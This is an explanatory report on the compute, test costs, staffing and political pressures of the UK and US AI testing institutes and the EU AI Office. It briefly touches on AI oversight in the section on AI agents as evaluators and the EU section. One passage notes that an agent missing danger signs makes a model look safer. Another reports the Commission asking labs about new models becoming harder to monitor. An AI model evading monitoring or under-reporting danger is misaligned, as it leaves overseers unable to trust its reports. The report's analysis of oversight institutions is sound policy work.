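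The institute was one of Isambard-AI's intended users from the start. Labmate Online's *Powerful supercomputer to advance AI research in UK* reported that when the first stage opened, the minister for AI, Viscount Camrose, named the institute among the organisations that would benefit. The complete machine is about 32 times as powerful as the first stage. Rooke (2025), in *STFC DRI Overview*, put it at 21 exaflops for AI work, or 21 billion billion operations a second, and described the second stage as still in testing in September 2025.

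In January 2026 the government also promised a sixfold increase in computing capacity at Cambridge (DSIT's *Targeted energy bill support and simpler access to legal guidance* (2026)), at a cost of £36 million according to Computer Weekly. The government's guidance page, *AI Research Resource*, now lists a Cambridge machine called Zenith, presumably the result of that upgrade, in place of Dawn. The page still listed Dawn on 25 August, according to govukdiff (2026), a log of edits to government web pages.

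The institute's share of this compute is not public. The government's Compute Roadmap of July 2025 included an allocation for the institute, but techUK, a trade association for technology companies, said "more detail is needed". Even a small share could be enough for testing, since the 128 to 512 chips in the FAS memo would be 2.3% to 9.4% of Isambard-AI.

Other users also want time on the machine, which can supply about 48 million chip-hours a year if every chip runs all the time. Ordinary research projects can apply for between 50,000 and 1.4 million chip-hours through UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity*, so the largest award is about 3% of a year's capacity. Start-ups backed by the government's Sovereign AI fund can get up to a million each, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute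 needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports on an evaluation of AIRR by the consultants London Economics, who found that capacity had been sufficient in the period they studied, when universities alone ran 414 projects, but that demand was starting to "appear constrained by system capacity". The institute's priority access is probably becoming more valuable, because priority matters more when the machine is busy.

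The machines also become outdated quickly. Salmon notes that in the year to November 2026 Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th in a world ranking of supercomputers, and Dawn from 92nd to 117th.

AIRR is well suited to running open-weight models and to research that involves training. It is much less useful for pre-deployment testing, because the lab normally runs its own model, and few labs would put an unreleased model's weights on a university's supercomputer. The £1.5 billion therefore doesn't reliably indicate how well the institute can check a lab's claims about its next model.

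#### The exascale machine

In October 2023 the Conservative government chose Edinburgh as the site for Britain's first exascale computer, a machine that can do at least a billion billion precise calculations a second. In August 2024 the new Labour government shelved the £800 million project, along with £500 million for expanding AIRR, and said its predecessor had promised the money without budgeting for it. Labour revived the Edinburgh project in June 2025 with up to £750 million. EPCC, the supercomputing centre at the University of Edinburgh that will run the machine, was still choosing a supplier in autumn 2026 and expects the service to start in the first quarter of 2028 (EPCC, 2026).

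The institute's £1.5 billion figure may date from before the cancellation. The first phase of AIRR cost about £300 million, and adding the two shelved sums gives £1.6 billion. If the figure comes from that total, most of the money was unavailable for ten months. The institute kept testing new models during that time, which is fairly good evidence that its tests don't depend on public supercomputers. Its longer-term research may have suffered more.

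The government has since enlarged its plans and wants to expand AIRR twentyfold by 2030, to 420 exaflops. Computer Weekly puts the government's total investment in public compute at over £2 billion.

### What the US institute can use

The US institute has not said how many chips it has. IFP's rule is to add 8% to the cost of staff and overheads for compute. Under that rule, the institute's current $10 million allocation would leave about $680,000 a year for chips. At $2.50 an hour per chip, this would rent 31 chips around the clock, almost enough for two copies of the trillion-parameter model.

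The Department of Energy is the obvious place to borrow more compute. Its national laboratories run some of the world's fastest supercomputers, and several have classified facilities, which the institute would need for questions about nuclear weapons. The FAS memo suggests using NIST's existing relationships with these laboratories to get temporary access, with a permanent partnership later for less sensitive tests. It estimates that the department's computing centre at Oak Ridge costs $200 million to $300 million a year to run, at least 20 times the institute's whole budget, so the institute couldn't pay for such a machine itself. But the laboratories' own scientists already compete for time on the supercomputers, and an allocation can take months, which is too long for a tester who has only two weeks' access to a model.

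The National Science Foundation started the National AI Research Resource as a pilot in January 2024 to give researchers, mostly at universities, time on federal machines and credits donated by companies. Its name is similar to the British programme's, but its purpose is different. Kelley (2026), in *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure*, reports that the foundation is launching a centre to widen access. The institute would benefit mainly indirectly, when academics use the machines to invent better tests.

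Prepaid credits from cloud companies are quicker to arrange. But Google and Microsoft, two of the largest cloud companies, have signed testing agreements with the institute, so free credits from either would make it depend on a company whose models it tests. Britain's new biosecurity lab will similarly depend on credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. Paying the ordinary price avoids most of that problem, and IFP points out that other agencies can buy evaluation work from the institute, which would help cover the bill.

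### Compute per person

Going by IFP's plan, a well-funded institute would buy roughly $31,000 of compute a year for each employee. That is 8% of the roughly $386,000 that an employee costs with overheads.

| Who | Calculation | Compute per person per year |
|---|---|---|
| IFP's planned institute | $386,000 × 8% | $31,000 |
| OpenAI median, August 2026 | $600 × 250 days | $150,000 |
| OpenAI median, November 2026 | $2,400 × 250 days | $600,000 |
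| OpenAI's heaviest users | $23,000 × 250 days | $5.75 million |

Fortune (2026) reported the August figure, a median of more than $600 a day, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) gives the figure for the heaviest users. By November the median researcher at OpenAI was using 19 times as much compute as IFP would allow each employee. One such researcher would use nearly all of the $680,000 that the present US institute could spend on compute under IFP's rule.

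The ratio of 19 is uncertain. OpenAI values its use at list prices, but running its own models must cost it less. If the true cost were a third of the list price, the ratio would be about six. Labs can also let an institute use a model for free while testing it, and that use would not appear in the institute's budget. The OpenAI figure is a median for researchers in general, and the company's evaluators may use more or less.

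Other differences make the gap look smaller than it is. OpenAI's figure covers AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out long tasks) but leaves out the chips its researchers use for experiments and training, while IFP's $31,000 has to cover all of these uses.

Use is also growing too fast for a yearly figure to mean much. Emberson reports the growth rate in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. After a year at that rate, median use would reach almost $10 million a day per researcher. Growth therefore has to slow soon, but the yearly figure of $600,000 could easily be too low for 2027.

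Any figure for Britain is a guess. If the UK institute used 10% of Isambard-AI and divided it among 100 technical staff, each would have about 48,000 chip-hours a year, worth $120,000 at $2.50 an hour. That would be well above the figure in IFP's plan and a little below OpenAI's median in August.

### What a test costs

Many tests are cheap enough that none of this should stop an institute from running them. The UK institute's hardest cyber test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy, cost a median of $168 per run for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The fastest run cost about $50. The median for the earlier GPT-6 Astra was $429. The 12 completed runs of the newer model and 11 of the older one cost around $7,000 in total, if the medians are close to the averages.

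The people who built the test cost far more than those runs. Designing, building and securing it took five months. If five people worked on it full time at £120,000 a year each, their pay alone came to £250,000, about 50 times the cost of the runs. An institute with good test designers and a small compute budget is in a much better position than one with a large compute budget and poor test designers.

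Tests are also getting cheaper to repeat. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, a run that costs $168 today would cost $13 in a year. But this mostly helps with old tests. An institute's most urgent work is on the newest models, which need harder tests, and those tend to take longer.

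#### Repeated trials

One run of Zero Energy costs $168. If the true success rate is 2%, testers need 149 attempts to be fairly sure of seeing at least one success, which would cost about $25,000. If the true rate is 0.5%, they need 598 attempts, which would cost about $100,000.

They would also want to vary the conditions. Running 149 attempts on each of five models, with and without safeguards and with two different sets of tools, would take 2,980 runs and cost about $500,000. That one test would use roughly three-quarters of what the US institute could spend on compute in a year under IFP's rule.

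Even this may be too low, because the $168 comes from runs in which the model succeeded and could stop. A model that fails may keep trying until it reaches the testers' limit on time or money. If a lab correctly claims that its model is harmless, the model fails in every run, so true claims tend to be the most expensive to check.

#### Long tasks

Time can limit testing more than money does. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours to finish Zero Energy, and the institute tested it from 10 to 13 November, at most 96 hours. Twelve runs in sequence would have taken about 185 hours, so some must have run in parallel. To fit 149 runs into the same four days, the institute would have to run about 24 at once, each with its own copy of the simulated network. The lab would also have to set aside enough chips to serve an unreleased model to all of them.

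An institute therefore needs a lot of compute for a few days before each model release and much less between releases. Renting compute or having priority on a shared machine suits that pattern better than owning hardware, at least for models the institute can run itself.

### AI agents as evaluation staff

The argument that tests are cheap to run depends on people doing most of the work around them. Labs are now giving more of that work to AI agents, so having more compute is becoming close to having more staff.

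Much of an evaluator's job looks suitable for agents. IFP describes evaluators reading hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to see whether it brute-forced an answer or failed because the question was faulty. Agents could read every page of every run and flag cases for people to check. They could also write variants of a test or repair the software around it. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Their success rate was 79% for checking training runs, which is fairly similar to reading evaluation logs, but only 25% for complex code that serves models to users. People would still have to check a sample of the agents' work, because an agent that misses a sign of danger in a log makes a model look safer than it is.

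Giving each of the UK institute's 100 technical staff as much AI as OpenAI's median researcher uses would cost $60 million at list prices. That is about £45 million, or three-quarters of the £60 million planned for 2026/27. Doing the same for 20 people at the US institute would cost $12 million, more than its whole allocation.

The institutes could not buy access to the same agents, either. A lab's evaluators can work with models the company hasn't released, sometimes for months. The UK institute started the Zero Energy test of GPT-6.2 Astra about a week before the launch. Permission to test a model also may not include permission to use it as an assistant on other work. If the best unreleased model is much better at building tests than the public ones, the lab's team can improve its methods faster than an equally talented institute that has to wait for the release.

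An institute that uses OpenAI's model to write secret test questions has to send those questions through OpenAI's systems, though contract terms could limit what the company stores. The model might also be poor at spotting weaknesses that it shares with the model under test, but a rival lab's model could check for those instead.

The institute could also run open-weight agents on its own machines. This would give it more privacy but less capable agents, since the best open-weight models are some months behind closed ones. In this case, its priority on public supercomputers would help with testing. A tenth of Isambard-AI is 545 chips, enough to run 34 copies of a trillion-parameter model, and each copy can serve several agents at once.

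## Staff losses and changes of leadership since 2025

Three directors of the US institute have left since February 2025, one of them after four days in the job. The UK institute has changed leaders about as often, but it still publishes tests of new American models, while the US institute stopped in June 2026. The number of departures is therefore a poor guide to how well an institute is functioning. The reasons each person left and who took over the work matter more.

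### Telling the kinds of departure apart

In ordinary turnover, people leave because their term ends, for family reasons, or because a new government wants its own person in the job. Others leave for better-paid work. A dismissal here means a job cut that would have affected anyone in the same post, for example when a budget cut falls on all recent hires. A political removal is aimed at one person because of their views, their friends or a former employer.

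It can be hard to tell from outside whether a dismissal was political. One test is whether an equally qualified person with a different past would have kept the job. If so, the dismissal was political. Official explanations help only a little, because both the employer and the person leaving often prefer to be polite.

### The American cuts of 2025

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI soon after returning to office in January 2025. This didn't abolish the US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department had set up in the same week as the order (Fortune, 2025). Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left on 5 February after about a year, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025). She had negotiated the first testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and she later joined Anthropic. Pay may have played a part, but the change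 of president is enough to explain the timing, so her departure looks like ordinary turnover.

Two weeks later, Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) reported that NIST was preparing to fire as many as about 500 probationary employees, though some of its sources cautioned that the number was not final. Lawfare put the number at 497. Probationary employees are mostly recent hires and have weaker protection against dismissal. The institute was only 15 months old, so a large part of its staff was presumably in that group. Anticipating the cuts, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) described the institute as "gutted", and Fortune called it "effectively done for".

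On 3 March NIST fired 73 probationary employees, about 15% of the number feared. According to Axios (2025), 42 of them worked in the offices that run CHIPS for America, which subsidises semiconductor manufacturing, and none of the 73 were technical staff. Nextgov's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (2025) gives a similar total.

| | People |
|---|---|
| Probationary staff NIST was expected to fire | 497 |
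| Probationary staff NIST fired in March 2025 | 73 |
| Of those, in the CHIPS offices | 42 |
| Of those, anywhere else in NIST | 31 |
| Of those, technical staff | 0 |

The institute therefore lost no testers and at most 31 people in this round, probably far fewer, since the 31 came from all the rest of NIST. NIST chose whom to dismiss by how recently they had started, so these were not political removals.

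APS News (2026) counts more than 700 departures from NIST in 2025, only about 80 of them through the government's deferred resignation programme, which paid employees for some months if they agreed to quit. Besides those 80 and the 73 people dismissed, around 550 retired, resigned or left for some other reason. NIST had roughly 3,400 employees at the start of the year, so it lost about a fifth of them.

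Nobody has published a separate figure for the institute. If it had 30 staff and they left at the same rate as everyone else at NIST, it would have lost six. This rough guess could be too low, because AI researchers can find other work more easily than most federal scientists. But losing six people over a year would still leave the institute with most of its staff, and Paul Christiano, its best-known researcher, stayed.

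The June 2025 renaming did not directly eliminate any jobs. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained at the time of "censorship and regulations", but ExecutiveGov reported that the renamed institute would remain in NIST with similar responsibilities, including tests for national security risks. Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*, thinks the change was more than cosmetic because it moved the emphasis from safety to standards and innovation. The institute kept testing for dangerous capabilities and continued to publish reports for a year.

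### Burns, Fall and Raman

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the institute, but he was out within days. MeriTalk, citing the *Washington Post*, says the White House had him removed after realising he had worked for Anthropic. In *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), the department says it decided to "move in a different direction" while Burns was still completing the paperwork for new staff, and picked someone else.

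The two accounts differ on whether Burns had properly started. They agree that the department wanted him and then changed its mind almost at once. The department did not complain about his qualifications. Anthropic was in a public fight with the administration at the time. It had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, had declared the company a supply chain risk. An equally good researcher from Google would probably have kept the job, so this was a political removal, the clearest at either institute.

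The damage extends to recruitment. Researchers who leave a lab for the government take a pay cut and usually give up shares, and Burns's case showed that they can then lose the new job in less than a week if the White House quarrels with their former employer. Anyone at Anthropic with an offer from the institute now has to weigh that risk. People at other labs that might later fall out with a president have to weigh it too, though to a lesser extent.

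His replacement, Chris Fall, had no such history. Fall ran the Department of Energy's Office of Science in Trump's first term, spent three years at the research organisation MITRE and then advised the deputy commerce secretary, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). The Commerce Department confirmed on 20 July, three months after his appointment, that he was resigning. An official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary (*Scoop*, 2026).

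That explanation may be true, but the department did not mention it in April, when its spokesman announced that Fall would be "the next Director" and praised his scientific leadership. In a letter to Lutnick, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, cited public reports that the White House "abruptly ousted" both men (Khanna, 2026). The evidence of an ouster is good for Burns but thin for Fall, whom Khanna describes elsewhere in the letter as having resigned. On the evidence so far, Fall's departure was probably ordinary turnover.

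Arvind Raman then became acting director while remaining director of NIST, a job he had started only on 30 June. He is a former dean of engineering at Purdue University. The Commerce Department told Axios in July that it expected to name a permanent director in the coming weeks. The permanent post was still vacant almost 16 weeks later, when ABC News carried the Associated Press's account on 8 November. Raman outranks anyone the department would be likely to appoint, which may help the institute in arguments with other agencies, but he also has to run the rest of NIST.

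### The halt to public assessments

In June 2026 administration officials told the institute to stop publishing reports on the models it reviewed. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, summarising the *Wall Street Journal*, names Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of the officials. The pause was to last while the government carried out an executive order Trump signed on 2 June. The institute could keep testing models internally and working with other agencies.

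The order invites companies to give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. It also gives much of the assessment work to other agencies. According to a letter from Republican senator Ted Budd, published by his office in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cyber defence agency are to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The head of the NSA decides when to share the results with developers and researchers. People familiar with the matter told the *Journal* that some officials believe the order assigns a new group to do what the institute already did.

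The institute has reasonable grounds for withholding some details, but it could still publish a model's overall result. A report that ranks models by how well they break into networks could help a criminal choose one, and classified tests can use knowledge that a public report would give away. Budd argued that publishing findings helps other researchers, and that warnings about weaknesses in Chinese models help American businesses avoid them.

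The halt was also narrower than some accounts suggest. ABC News describes the institute as having stopped publishing its research, but NIST's own list of the institute's publications includes several from after June:

- an assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2, which CAISI (2026) completed on 8 July
- a joint assessment with the UK institute of Kimi K3, another Chinese model, released on 23 July
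- an assessment of GLM-5.3, a model that came out in August
- a guide to handling incidents during training and testing
- the draft guide to measuring uplift

The list has no new assessment of an American model, though American results still appear as a comparison for Chinese ones. For example, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. In practice, the institute seems free to publish research methods and results on foreign models, but not a report on a new model from OpenAI or Anthropic.

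Even the institute's reports on Chinese models may have become narrower. Khanna complains that it no longer publishes findings on whether the models repeat Communist Party propaganda or censor their answers. Trump's AI Action Plan had called for the institute to study this and, where appropriate, publish the results.

No tester lost a job because of any of this, so staff figures don't show it. The institute can still check a lab's claims for the government, but voters, customers and most of Congress can't see what it finds. A smaller sign of trouble had come in May, when the Commerce Department took down, without explanation, a web page about the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details* predicted that people on all sides would read the deletion as evidence of disagreement inside the government.

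### The White House reporting line

NIST adopted the term "super intelligence" quickly after Trump's order of 29 September. Its main AI page, which dates from 2017 and is now titled *Super intelligence*, was last changed the next day. The institute has a new name, but the job NIST gives it has hardly changed.

Changes in who directs the work could matter more. In early October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). He named four officials to lead it, but it has no legal authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Reuters reported later that month that officials from the institute would move to the White House. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press about an informal reporting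 arrangement, which sounds looser than a move. The White House didn't answer the AP's specific questions about the institute.

A critical reading is that the institute has lost independence it needs. Testers who report to the president's staff may hesitate to call a model dangerous when the president wants it released, and officials could soften a finding before anyone else sees it. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped such institutions would have nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. An informal reporting line is also harder to oversee than a formal one, because Congress has no document to ask for.

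On the favourable reading, the institute's independence had mainly meant that powerful people could ignore it. When the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearing house for finding and fixing software flaws, it didn't name the institute among the agencies involved, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months*. A direct line to the White House might bring the institute's results to decision-makers, which could lead to funding.

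So far the gains haven't appeared. By early November the institute's yearly allocation had not risen, and it had not resumed public reports on American models. But the critics may put too much weight on the reporting line. The institute still answered only to NIST and the Commerce Department when the White House had Burns removed in April and when officials stopped the reports in June. Its formal distance from the president had given it little protection, so it was already less independent than the organisation chart suggested.

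### Turnover at the UK institute

Britain's institute dropped the word "safety" from its name in February 2025 but kept its funding. Its first director was Oliver Ilott, a civil servant. In September 2025 the government appointed an interim director who had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, as Transformer first reported. By the end of November 2026 the institute had two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who wrote the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) in that capacity.

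The institute's two senior scientists, Jade Leung and Geoffrey Irving, both gave up their full-time posts in 2026 for personal reasons, and neither went to a lab. Leung stepped down at the end of September and also stopped being the prime minister's adviser on AI. According to the Cabinet Office, she will serve as vice-chair, advise the government's AI Taskforce on security and hold a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution.

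Some staff have left the UK institute for frontier labs. Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI fired in October 2026, had worked at the institute before he joined the company. The institute doesn't publish how many others have made the same move. The labs' higher pay is an obvious reason to leave, but research interests and the labs' computing power would attract some people even at equal pay.

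Departures for better-paid work are the hardest losses to track at either institute. Several newspapers report it when a director leaves, but an engineer's move to Anthropic may appear only on LinkedIn. The public record therefore probably overstates political removals relative to departures for better pay. ABC News reports that the US institute "has experienced departures" but doesn't give a number or the reasons.

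### What explains the difference

#### Legal basis

The British institute may have had an easier time partly because of the legal position of its staff. Neither institute has a law of its own, so that can't explain the difference. British civil servants are supposed to serve governments of any party, and ministers can't normally pick or sack them individually, which makes it harder to push out a director over a former employer. This protection is limited because many of the institute's senior technical staff have temporary 24-month appointments, which a hostile minister could let run out.

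#### Parent department

The Commerce Department was too weak to protect the institute in these cases, even though the institute is housed at NIST, which has a long reputation for neutral technical work. But the department doesn't seem to have been the main source of the trouble. It had chosen Burns, and the White House objected. The national cyber director, who helped to stop the reports, also works outside the department. In Britain, the new government is breaking up the institute's parent department but has still promised the institute more money.

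#### Party politics

In the United States, party politics was probably not the main cause, because the worst damage did not come when power changed hands. Most of the cuts that people feared in early 2025 missed the institute, and the removal of Burns and the halt to its reports came more than a year later under the same president. The institute also has Republican support. Budd asked for its reports to resume, and the Republican-majority House Science Committee voted unanimously to establish the institute in law.

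The British institute has had support from both main parties too. De Zoete advised the Conservative prime minister Rishi Sunak on AI and now helps run the institute under Labour.

#### Personal trust

Trust between particular people is the explanation that best fits these events. Burns lost his job because of whom he had worked for. Leung advised the prime minister while helping to run the institute, so someone from the institute was present when others might have questioned its value. In Washington, the people with that kind of access kept changing. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported in June that David Sacks, Trump's lead adviser on AI until March, was stepping back from daily involvement, that another adviser was about to leave, and that influence was passing to a wider group that included Lutnick. If an institute has no firm ally in such a group, the group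 can decide against it before its director hears about the dispute.

Trust is only part of the explanation, because the American institute's work also has higher stakes for its own government. A bad result for a new OpenAI model could cost an American company billions of dollars or reveal something the NSA would rather keep secret. Most of the companies the UK institute tests are American, so a critical report does much less harm to British ministers. The UK institute's stability is therefore partly untested. It has been through a change of party and a change of prime minister, but not a serious quarrel between its own government and a lab whose former staff work at the institute. If its position depends on trust, Leung's move is a risk, since whoever replaces her as the prime minister's adviser may have no connection to the institute.

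### What a statute would have prevented

Jay Obernolte's bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would make the US institute harder to abolish and, Transformer argues, help insulate it from political influence. A statute in February 2025 would have settled whether the institute could survive without Biden's order, but it would have done less about most of what happened next.

| Event | Kind | Would putting the institute into law have prevented it? |
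|---|---|---|
| Kelly leaves, February 2025 | Ordinary turnover | No |
| NIST fires 73 people, March 2025 | Dismissal | Probably not |
| New names, June 2025 and autumn 2026 | No direct loss of staff | Yes, if the law fixed the name |
| Burns removed, April 2026 | Political removal | Only if the law protected the director |
| Halt to reports on American models, June 2026 | Loss of a function | Only if the law required publication |
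| Fall resigns, July 2026 | Ordinary turnover, with some doubt | No |
| Informal White House reporting, autumn 2026 | Change of control | Probably not |

The dismissals of March 2025 are the best evidence that a law can require an office to exist without protecting the jobs of its staff. The CHIPS programme had an act of Congress behind it and tens of billions of dollars to award. As Nextgov reported, an employee told the news site GovExec that NIST had fired two-thirds of the programme's staff in one day, while the AI safety institute, which had no law of its own, lost no technical staff. NIST itself has existed in law since 1901 and still lost about a fifth of its staff in a year.

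Burns would have needed a fixed term that the president could end only for a stated cause, such as misconduct. Even that protection might have failed, because Trump has challenged such limits in court. It also would not have helped Burns if the White House had objected a week earlier, before the appointment took effect.

A duty to publish looks more practical. Congress could require the institute to release a summary of each assessment within, for example, 60 days, and to put the sensitive details in a classified annex for the relevant committees. Officials could still delay a report or remove most of its substance, but legislators would know that the report existed. The same law could set a deadline for naming a permanent director. If Congress passes a bill without these duties, a president could comply fully and still leave the institute with a part-time head and no public reports on American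 models.

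## The European Union's AI Office and the smaller institutes

The European Union's AI Office has legal powers that the American and British institutes lack. It opened in 2024 as part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and enforces the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from labs, test their models and seek fines. But its unit for frontier models has only about 40 people, and the EU pays them less than the UK institute pays its testers. Several other countries have smaller institutes, which partly make up for having few staff by testing together.

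### What a regulator has to prove

A testing institute tries to find out what a model can do, but a regulator also has to decide whether the company broke the law. In the invented case of the eight testers, three break-ins were enough to refute the lab's claim, and an institute could stop there. The AI Act requires the makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, but it doesn't forbid a model that can break into networks. The AI Office would therefore also have to show that the lab's assessment was careless or its safeguards too weak.

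The office can request documents (Article 91), evaluate a model and demand access to it (Article 92), order a company to make changes (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101), according to Gao (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. The fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. A lab with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million, so it would have good reason to hire experts to challenge the tests. The office's testers therefore need to record their tools, settings and failed runs well enough for a court to follow. An institute that privately warns a lab about a weakness can be less formal.

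*The AI Office is hiring* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) argues that these powers set the office apart from bodies that need a company's permission to see its models. This is mostly true once a model is on the market, but the office's position is weaker before release. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) relays a New York Times finding that the Act generally exempts testing done before a model's release, which left the Hugging Face break-in in a legal grey area. The UK institute had no legal powers, but it tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its launch.

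The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Later, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about their safety incidents, including how many had happened, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

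Questions like these take expertise to write, and following up on the answers takes even more. If a lab replies that its monitoring catches 99% of bad behaviour, for example, someone at the AI Office has to ask how the lab measured the 1% that the monitoring missed.

### Staff

In June 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. She said most of the unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cyber security (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). A month later Stan put the unit's staff at 36, perhaps because the Commission's figure included people who had not yet started or had since left.

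The total of 140 overstates the office's capacity to check labs, because some of its staff promote AI rather than regulate it. The European Commission lists six units, including one called "Excellence in AI and Robotics". The "AI Safety" and "Regulation and Compliance" units do most of the enforcement. Together they had 71 people in summer 2026, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

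| Date | Whole office | Staff closest to enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | About 85 | About 30 on the AI Act |
| September 2025 | Over 125 | Not given |
| June 2026 | Over 140 | Over 40 in the safety unit |
| July 2026 | Not given | 71 in the safety and compliance units |
| 2027 (planned) | Not given | About 40 more across those two units |

The September 2025 figure comes from Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, which also reports that the office wanted to recruit 35 more people by the end of that year. That would have brought it to about 160 staff, so it had probably missed the target by June 2026.

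The posts planned for 2027 cover more than testing. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) invites applications from technology specialists, legal officers, operations specialists and paralegals, and says the number of jobs depends on the 2027 budget. The technology specialists would build and run evaluations and work with the lawyers to investigate possible breaches of the law.

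### Contracts and pay

The new staff will be contract agents, with one-year contracts that the Commission can extend to a maximum of six years. The European Commission's *Make a difference* (2026), an advert for a legal officer, also lists a nine-month probation period. Six years is three times as long as the UK institute's temporary appointments, but the office will still lose some of its most experienced people when they reach the limit, unless it can find them another kind of post.

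Technology specialists belong to function group IV, the highest of the four groups for contract agents. Fusion for Energy's *Remuneration* (2025) gives the monthly salaries below, and the European Defence Agency's *Remuneration* (2025) links experience to grade. Both EU bodies use the same scale. The AI Office may place some recruits in different grades, since the Commission has its own rules for recognising experience.

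| Experience | Starting grade | Basic salary per month | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 years | 13 | €4,449 | €53,400 |
| 5 to 17 years | 14 | €5,034 | €60,400 |
| 17 years or more | 16 | €6,445 | €77,300 |

At about €1.14 to the pound, €77,300 is £68,000, so a specialist with 17 years' experience would start on roughly what the UK institute pays its most junior technical staff. The gap in take-home pay is smaller, because EU employees pay a low EU tax instead of national income tax and can get allowances for living abroad or having a family, but it is still large for senior people. Anthropic's lowest advertised salary for an alignment researcher in London, £260,000, is nearly four times £68,000.

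Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, told Transformer that these salaries would be good in almost any other sector but "don't compete" with what AI experts can earn. The British government partly solved a similar problem with the technical talent allowance. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, said the EU's rigid pay scales leave little room for a similar measure.

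The rules on who can apply probably hurt recruitment just as much. Candidates must be EU citizens, work in Brussels, know two EU languages and pass a standard test for contract staff. The citizenship rule excludes most researchers in San Francisco and nearly all British ones, while the UK institute can consider people of almost any nationality. Transformer also reports pressure to balance hiring across the 27 member states, although the Commission says in its adverts that it reserves no jobs for any nationality.

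The office has still hired some strong people, including Jan Brauner from Oxford and RAND, Simon Möller from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the UK institute. But at least two people left it for the UK institute in 2025. So the office competes for testers with the UK institute, which pays better, as well as with the labs.

### The vacant senior posts

The safety unit had no permanent head for about a year and a half after the office opened. In December 2025 the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse, who had two decades of experience in digital policy (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*). By then the Act's duties for makers of general-purpose models had applied for four months.

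The lead scientific adviser's post took even longer to fill. The Commission had considered appointing one of its own officials. Petropoulos and Reddel objected in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* that few officials would have the credentials, and that without a respected scientist the office would struggle to attract others. Applications closed in December 2024, but Euronews (2025) reported that the job was still unfilled the following May, despite dozens of applicants.

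The Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate by the end of July 2026, about 19 months after the deadline. The University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office* describes him as a professor of verification and control, a field in which researchers seek mathematical ways to establish that a system behaves as intended. Petropoulos and Reddel had wanted an outside scientist of this kind, but he arrived too late to influence the office's first two years of hiring.

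### What the critics asked for

An early 2025 article in European Business Review called the office "massively understaffed". In December 2024 Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, argued that the safety and compliance units needed at least 200 people. If the Commission fills all 40 new posts and nobody leaves, the two units will have 111 people at the end of 2027, a little over half of Voss's minimum. In autumn 2026 he said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like.

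Researchers mostly complained about the speed of hiring. Risto Uuk, who writes the newsletter and works for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter AI rules, said candidates took other jobs while waiting for the Commission. Siddhi Pal of Interface, a think tank, thought faster hiring would be of limited help because so few AI experts have European nationality.

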